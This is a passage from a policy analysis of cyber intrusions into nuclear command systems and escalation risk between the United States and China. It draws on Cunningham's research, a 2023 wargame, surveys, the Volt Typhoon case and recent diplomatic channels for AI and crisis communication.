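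This shows that informed people in China knew about the problem by 2021, but not that the generals who approve PLA operations did. Levite and colleagues observe that Chinese scholars and officials do not discuss these concerns explicitly and prefer to draw lessons from cases such as Stuxnet. In a foreword, the president of the Shanghai institute, Chen Dongxiao, wrote that states lack a full and accurate picture of the threat. A simpler explanation for Chinese support for a promise to stay out of NC3 is that China has the smaller arsenal and fears an American first strike, so it would gain more than the United States from keeping the other side's hackers out.

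The documents therefore show only that PLA writers up to 2017 said very little in public about the discovery of an intrusion in a crisis, not that they were unaware of the risk. The reason for their silence may not matter much when China is the intruder, because officers who have never considered the risk and officers who think it negligible will both enter American networks without expecting a violent response. The reason matters more when China is the victim. Leaders who regard foreign reconnaissance as routine have less reason to strike when they discover it, but Xi's 2016 speech does not suggest that he regards hidden intruders as routine.

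### Cunningham's later research

Cunningham returned to these questions in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), a book about how China came to rely on cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles. She calls the policy "strategic substitution". In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, she explains that Chinese leaders wanted to be able to pressure the United States in a war over Taiwan. They did not believe that threats to use nuclear weapons first would be credible, and building conventional forces good enough to win would have taken decades. They chose weapons that would let them threaten serious damage sooner and leave the United States to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

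China began looking for cyber weapons after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Washington called the bombing an accident, but China's leaders did not believe this. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that many parts of the PLA then took up hacking with little coordination. By about 2010 the leadership had realised that China itself depended on vulnerable networks. During the PLA's review of its cyber doctrine, which began in 2012, participants complained that everyone was "fighting their own war" and warned that careless operations would harm the national interest. At the end of 2015 China put its military hackers into a new organisation, the Strategic Support Force, under tighter central control.

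Buchanan and Cunningham's 2020 article noted Chinese concern about unauthorised attacks and about adversaries overreacting. The later research revises the article in one important respect, by showing that Chinese leaders reorganised their forces partly because they worried about where PLA hacking might lead. The evidence still concerns attacks and unruly hackers. In the two interviews, Cunningham never describes Chinese officials worrying that the Americans might discover ordinary spying and misread it.

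The research also makes the 2015 promise by Obama and Xi to give up commercial hacking look like a weaker precedent. Acton used it to suggest that states might keep an agreement about NC3. But Cunningham notes that big drops in PLA hacking coincided with meetings at which China's military leadership approved its own reforms, so the Americans were partly "pushing on an open door". An NC3 agreement, by contrast, would have to restrain hackers whom both governments want to keep using.

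Cunningham's theory suggests another reading of the Chinese silence. She thinks one feature that makes a weapon suitable for strategic substitution is that using it risks inadvertent nuclear escalation, which helps frighten the other side. Leaders who rely on such a threat would have little interest in eliminating that risk. But the theory concerns attacks during a war, and a government gains no leverage from code its rival doesn't know about, so it would be a stretch to conclude that China wants its spying to alarm the United States.

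Cunningham says that strategic substitution led Chinese leaders to believe they could control a conflict just below the nuclear threshold. Kania (2025), in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, a review of the book, finds this confidence worrying because either side could botch a signal or misread one. For example, she says, an intruder's presence in a sensitive network during a crisis could look like aggression even if it was meant as a deterrent. If Kania is right, the two militaries resemble each other more than the 2020 article suggested, since Cyber Command was also confident that it could manage escalation.

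China reorganised its forces again in 2024, disbanding the Strategic Support Force, and the PLA now has a separate Cyberspace Force. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that it was unclear how well the earlier consolidation had worked. Kania sees the new force as part of the same move towards central control, but reports little evidence of a body that coordinates cyber operations with China's other means of deterrence. Central control should make rogue operations less likely, but the people in charge may still not consider what would happen if the Americans found an intrusion.

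Cunningham also mentions that China has studied Russia's cyber attacks in Ukraine, which achieved little, to judge whether such attacks are useful for coercion. If Chinese leaders decide they are not, an American intrusion may frighten them less. That would favour the pathway in which leaders hold back because the threat seems minor.

### Dialogue and hotlines

In 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham found that the two governments had few ways to clear up a misunderstanding. US defence secretary Chuck Hagel had briefed Chinese officials on American military cyber strategy in 2014 but received no briefing in return. Military talks looked possible until the Justice Department indicted PLA officers for industrial espionage that year. The two countries had a cyber crime hotline, which connected the Americans to China's police ministry, and a general defence hotline agreed in 2008. By contrast, the United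 States had arranged separate cyber channels with Russia for leaders, security officials and technicians.

Buchanan and Cunningham feared that without a dedicated line, American and Chinese national security officials with no expertise in cyber operations would have to discuss an intrusion. A better line would bring in experts sooner, but it would not make an intruder's assurances easier to believe.

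The article ends with two recommendations. The first is that scholars should make the PLA more aware of the risks of OPE. They could get around Chinese secrecy by discussing a problem that already worries Chinese experts, which is that either country might mistake a third party's hackers for the other's. The Carnegie study, under way since 2017, was doing much of this work. The second is that the Pentagon and Cyber Command should explain their principles for managing the risk, as the US government had done with its rules for disclosing software flaws. This might give China a model to copy, though Chinese officers would have little reason to trust that American hackers follow these principles.

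Levite and colleagues found a deeper obstacle. The Americans wanted China to admit it had offensive cyber forces before talking about restraint. China wanted the United States to acknowledge its own superiority and that its cyber strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Chinese officials also thought the two countries had to build trust before they could agree on particular problems, while American officials thought solving those problems would build trust.

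Under one version of the study's NC3 promise, neither side would have to list its core systems in advance. A state that found the other's hackers in one of those systems would say so and expect them to leave at once. This would give frightened leaders something to do other than attack. But the victim would have to reveal that it had detected the intrusion and that the network mattered to its nuclear forces, and it could not be sure that the intruder had gone.

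Relations between the two governments had improved on paper by late 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the AI arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

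Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. The Pentagon's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), does not mention cyber operations. Writing in the Russian magazine *Profile* in mid-November, Tserkovny (2026) relayed a report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum.

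Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had made a similar commitment about using nuclear weapons in 2024. These promises address a different danger, because in every pathway Buchanan and Cunningham describe, a human already decides whether to use force.

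The AI incident channel might prove more relevant. If an AI agent broke into a military network, the victim could reasonably report it as an AI incident and ask for an explanation. But the victim might not be able to tell whether an AI agent or a person had planted the code, and the intruder would still have the same reasons to say nothing.

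## What experiments and real intrusions show

Official documents are a poor guide to what leaders would do when war is near, so researchers have also put people into simulated crises. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the most ambitious of these experiments, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which is evenly matched with its nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State incites an uprising in a border region of Our State, declares the region its own and says it would use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, and nobody played Other State.

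Schneider and colleagues varied only what the teams knew about hacking. Some teams had an exploit that would get into Other State's nuclear command network (NC3) and stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that Other State had such an exploit against them. Of the remaining teams, some had both the exploit and the weakness, and some had neither. The instructions described the exploits as very likely to work. This was deliberately unrealistic, because if even a tool this powerful had no effect on the players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

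| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Attacked rival's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30% (pooled) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (pooled) | 0% |

The pooled figure covers all the teams without an exploit, almost a third of which still included one in their plans.

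No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. The rates in the two groups with an exploit were 21% and 11%. If the groups were about equal in size, those rates represent roughly six teams and three teams, so the difference could easily be chance. In the second scenario, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The share was almost 90% among teams with an exploit and lowest among teams with only the weakness.

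Knowing about the weakness therefore did not immediately push teams to strike first. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Acton worries instead about leaders who believe they can still launch today but may not be able to tomorrow.

Many teams did respond to the weakness in another dangerous way, by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the decision. In one plan described by Schneider and colleagues, a team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Such an order reduces the pressure to fire first, but a fault mistaken for hacking could then start a nuclear war.

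The exploit made players bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, or the systems that control them, before the enemy can use them. Twenty planned to do this through the NC3 exploit, and 19 combined the exploit with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. The other four planned counterforce without hacking, and none of them had been given an exploit. Teams with an exploit and no weakness of their own were more likely to choose air or naval strikes. The instructions were equally cautious about the exploit and the weakness, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness, which Schneider and colleagues had not expected.

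The game only partly tests the 2020 article. Players knew from their instructions that Other State could disable their nuclear forces, so they did not face the distinction problem of working out what an intruder wanted. The game also measured nuclear stability, whereas Buchanan and Cunningham asked about force of any kind, and by the second scenario Other State had already invaded. It does test whether fear of a crippling cyber attack makes people resort to nuclear weapons, and for these players it did not.

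The results for cyber attacks are less reassuring. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with only the exploit used it, and teams that also had the weakness used it about half as often. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, compared with 92% of teams with both. That difference is only about three teams, but it is clearer that being vulnerable no longer held teams back. One of the teams with both wrote in the second scenario that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised, and would therefore attack Other State's to buy time. Buchanan and Cunningham count a cyber attack as force, so this reasoning is close to their account of inadvertent escalation.

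Players were more cautious in earlier games at the US Naval War College. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller describes a series from 2011 to 2016 in which American officials and experts played through crises. In five of the six games, they launched cyber attacks only after conventional ones because they thought hacking was highly escalatory. In the later game, many players attacked NC3 because they thought it was less escalatory than the alternatives. The games and players were too different to show that opinion had changed. But if American and Chinese leaders disagree as widely as these players did about what a cyber attack means, each could easily misjudge the other.

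### Surveys and counts of incidents

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority and published in full in 2019. Almost 1,100 Americans recruited online each read about an attack on US critical infrastructure. The researchers varied the damage and whether the attackers used hacking, conventional air strikes or nuclear weapons. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyber attack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

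The result suggests that people see hacking as less provocative even when it does the same harm. But 42% is a large minority, and the respondents were members of the public reacting to an attack that had already happened. A leader who finds an intruder has to decide how to respond without knowing whether an attack will follow.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, draw a gloomier conclusion from the same survey. They argue that an adversary has more reason to try a surprise cyber attack if the United States would not take it very seriously. Evidence that victims stay calm could therefore encourage attackers, but only if attackers believe it.

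In a statistical study of what governments have done, *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and most of it was limited. Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover* reports that three of 110 cyber incidents between states in the same period were connected to a military dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Only one of the three, Russia's hacking of Georgian websites in 2008, came before the dispute, and the researchers doubted that it had led to the war.

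Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, checked a later version of the dataset against the usual scholarly definition of a crisis and found that none of its disputes included one. The dataset therefore supports the view that hacking rarely causes a crisis, but it contains no evidence about what hacking does once a crisis has begun.

He makes a similar objection to *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019), which called cyber operations "a valuable escalatory offramp". Its experiments did put people in a crisis, but the participants said whether they wanted to escalate before they saw their options, and the researchers had decided beforehand which options were de-escalatory. The experiments show that people who want to calm a crisis like cyber options, but not that those options would calm the other side.

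*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* objects that such research relies on Americans and cannot easily reproduce a great-power crisis. These objections still largely hold. The 2023 wargame partly addresses the first, since about 29% of its players were not American and some sessions took place in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. But none took place in China, and Schneider and colleagues left the effect of players' cultures to future research. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the Chinese side of a crisis.

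### Two American scares

Real intrusions can at least show how officials react when they don't know what an intruder wants. In the Solar Sunrise case of February 1998, hackers got into the US military's logistics and communications networks while Washington was preparing for a possible conflict with Iraq. John Campbell, the general in charge of information operations on the Joint Staff, worried that disabling one part of the system would make it hard to deploy forces. Several parts of the government had begun preparing a response before investigators traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

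Campbell's worry is an example of the fear of military disadvantage that Buchanan and Cunningham describe. A military exercise a few months earlier had also primed American officials to see danger by alarming them about the damage hackers could do. But they had time to investigate and did so.

The other scare, Moonlight Maze, began the same year, when Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks. Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called it "cyberwar reconnaissance". John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told the congressional intelligence committees in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States then hacked into Russian computers to learn more.

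Buchanan's theory predicts that step, but as far as the public record shows, the sequence stopped there. Lindsay's point about restraint therefore fits both cases, even though officials in both feared something worse than they had found.

### Volt Typhoon

The case closest to the 2020 article became public in May 2023, when Microsoft announced that Chinese state hackers, whom it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam has major American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

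In a joint advisory in February 2024, the FBI, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA went further. They said that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies assessed with high confidence that the hackers were preparing for disruption, which the 2020 article calls operational preparation of the environment (OPE).

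They inferred this from the hackers' targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary spying, since a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort. The hackers collected passwords and documents about industrial control equipment, and they were hard to notice because they relied on administrative tools already installed on their victims' machines. The security company Dragos reported that they stayed for more than 300 days in the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and took information about how the grid was laid out and run.

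As Buchanan and Cunningham had expected, the distinction problem was less severe here than it would be in a military command network. But a country can know that hackers have prepared an attack without knowing whether they have decided to carry it out. The hackers could have been planning to disrupt an American deployment, or giving Beijing an option it hoped never to use.

Chinese officials publicly denied responsibility, and a Chinese government cyber agency attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware group. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

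If the Americans understood correctly, the intrusions also served as a threat now that their discovery was public. That complicates the idea that victims misread harmless spying. The danger in Geneva was that one side may have meant its message as deterrence and the other could take it as preparation for war.

The US government responded without force. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to remove malware from hundreds of American home and office routers the hackers had used to hide their traffic. The government also warned companies, published technical advice and complained to Beijing. This looks like strong evidence of restraint, since American officials were confident they had found OPE in systems their armed forces and citizens depend on.

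American officials were not in a crisis, though, so they could spend months tracing the hackers and years trying to remove them, with little reason to expect an attack that week. Had they made the same discovery while Chinese ships were gathering for a blockade of Taiwan, a failure at a port could have held up American forces when even a day's delay mattered. Leaders who already expected to fight would also have seen less to lose by using force. The peacetime response shows that American officials do not regard OPE by itself as a reason for war, but it leaves open what they would do if they thought the war was coming anyway.

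In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that Chinese communications, finance, power and defence systems rely on. The ministry said the agency first stole data from employees' phones in 2022, and later used 42 hacking tools against the centre's networks and tried to reach a ground-based timing system so that it could disable the system in future.

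Beijing has an interest in portraying the United States as the worse offender, so the accusation is weak evidence of what the NSA did or what Chinese leaders privately believe. But it shows that a Chinese security agency is willing to describe an alleged American intrusion as preparation for sabotage. Each government has now publicly accused the other of OPE, and in a crisis officials on both sides would have these accusations in mind when they found a new intrusion.

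### When hacking calms a crisis and when it makes one worse

Healey and Jervis think scholars disagree about escalation partly because they have different conditions in mind. In fairly peaceful times, they argue, hacking works as a pressure release. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond violently. The main publicly known case of a physical strike in response to hacking is Israel's 2019 bombing of a building used by Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave a warning beforehand, so the building was empty.

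Healey and Jervis see several ways this could change. Constant hacking might provoke a crisis, because operations have become steadily more aggressive. The main American military cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. A crisis with other causes could also lead states to use cyber weapons they had held back. In the most severe crises, Healey and Jervis expect an "escalation inversion", in which leaders are tempted to attack early because of the same features that made hacking a safe outlet. A cyber attack seems bloodless and reversible, and the attacker may lose the chance by waiting. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told them that the incentives to open any military conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

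No historical case tests the inversion, but the 2023 wargame offers some evidence. As the crisis worsened, the share of teams with only an exploit that attacked NC3 rose from 45% to 82%, and a team's own weakness no longer discouraged such attacks. But teams with only a weakness remained cautious about nuclear weapons. The inversion seems to apply more readily to cyber attacks than to decisions to use nuclear weapons.

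Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, looks to how networks are built to explain the difference. A network consists of nodes, such as command posts or data centres, and the links between them. If everything passes through a few large hubs, an attacker who disables one can bring down much of the system. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it can lose many of them and still work. Governments still often prefer hubs for nuclear weapons because hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can give an order.

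| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes and routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks shared | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear network separate | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but inefficient and expensive |

On this account, deliberate escalation is most likely when attackers are certain what they are hitting and how much damage they will do. A separate, centralised nuclear network gives them both. If conventional forces share its hubs, an attacker who wants only to win a conventional battle may cripple nuclear command by mistake. Spreading the network out makes a decisive attack harder, but its owners may not understand all its connections, so failures can surprise them. Schneider considers attacks that undermine leaders' trust in their data the most dangerous.

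These are hypotheses, and outsiders cannot easily check them because governments keep the layout of their nuclear networks secret. But they fit the wargame, in which an exploit that could shut down all of Other State's NC3 emboldened the teams that had it. In the Texas National Security Review interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider said that uncertainty about hacking slowed her players down, while having cyber weapons made them more confident. She considers deliberate escalation the most likely of her pathways on the evidence so far.

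Her argument is mainly about attacks, but it also applies to the discovery of an intruder. In the Taiwan illustration, Chinese leaders would have more to fear from American code in a hub that carried every order than from the same code in one of twenty interchangeable relays. China could build those relays without American consent, so building them would be easier than agreeing on a mutual ban on hacking NC3. But if the relays also served conventional forces, American hackers would have more reason to enter them, and Chinese investigators could find intruders in more places without being able to tell their purpose.
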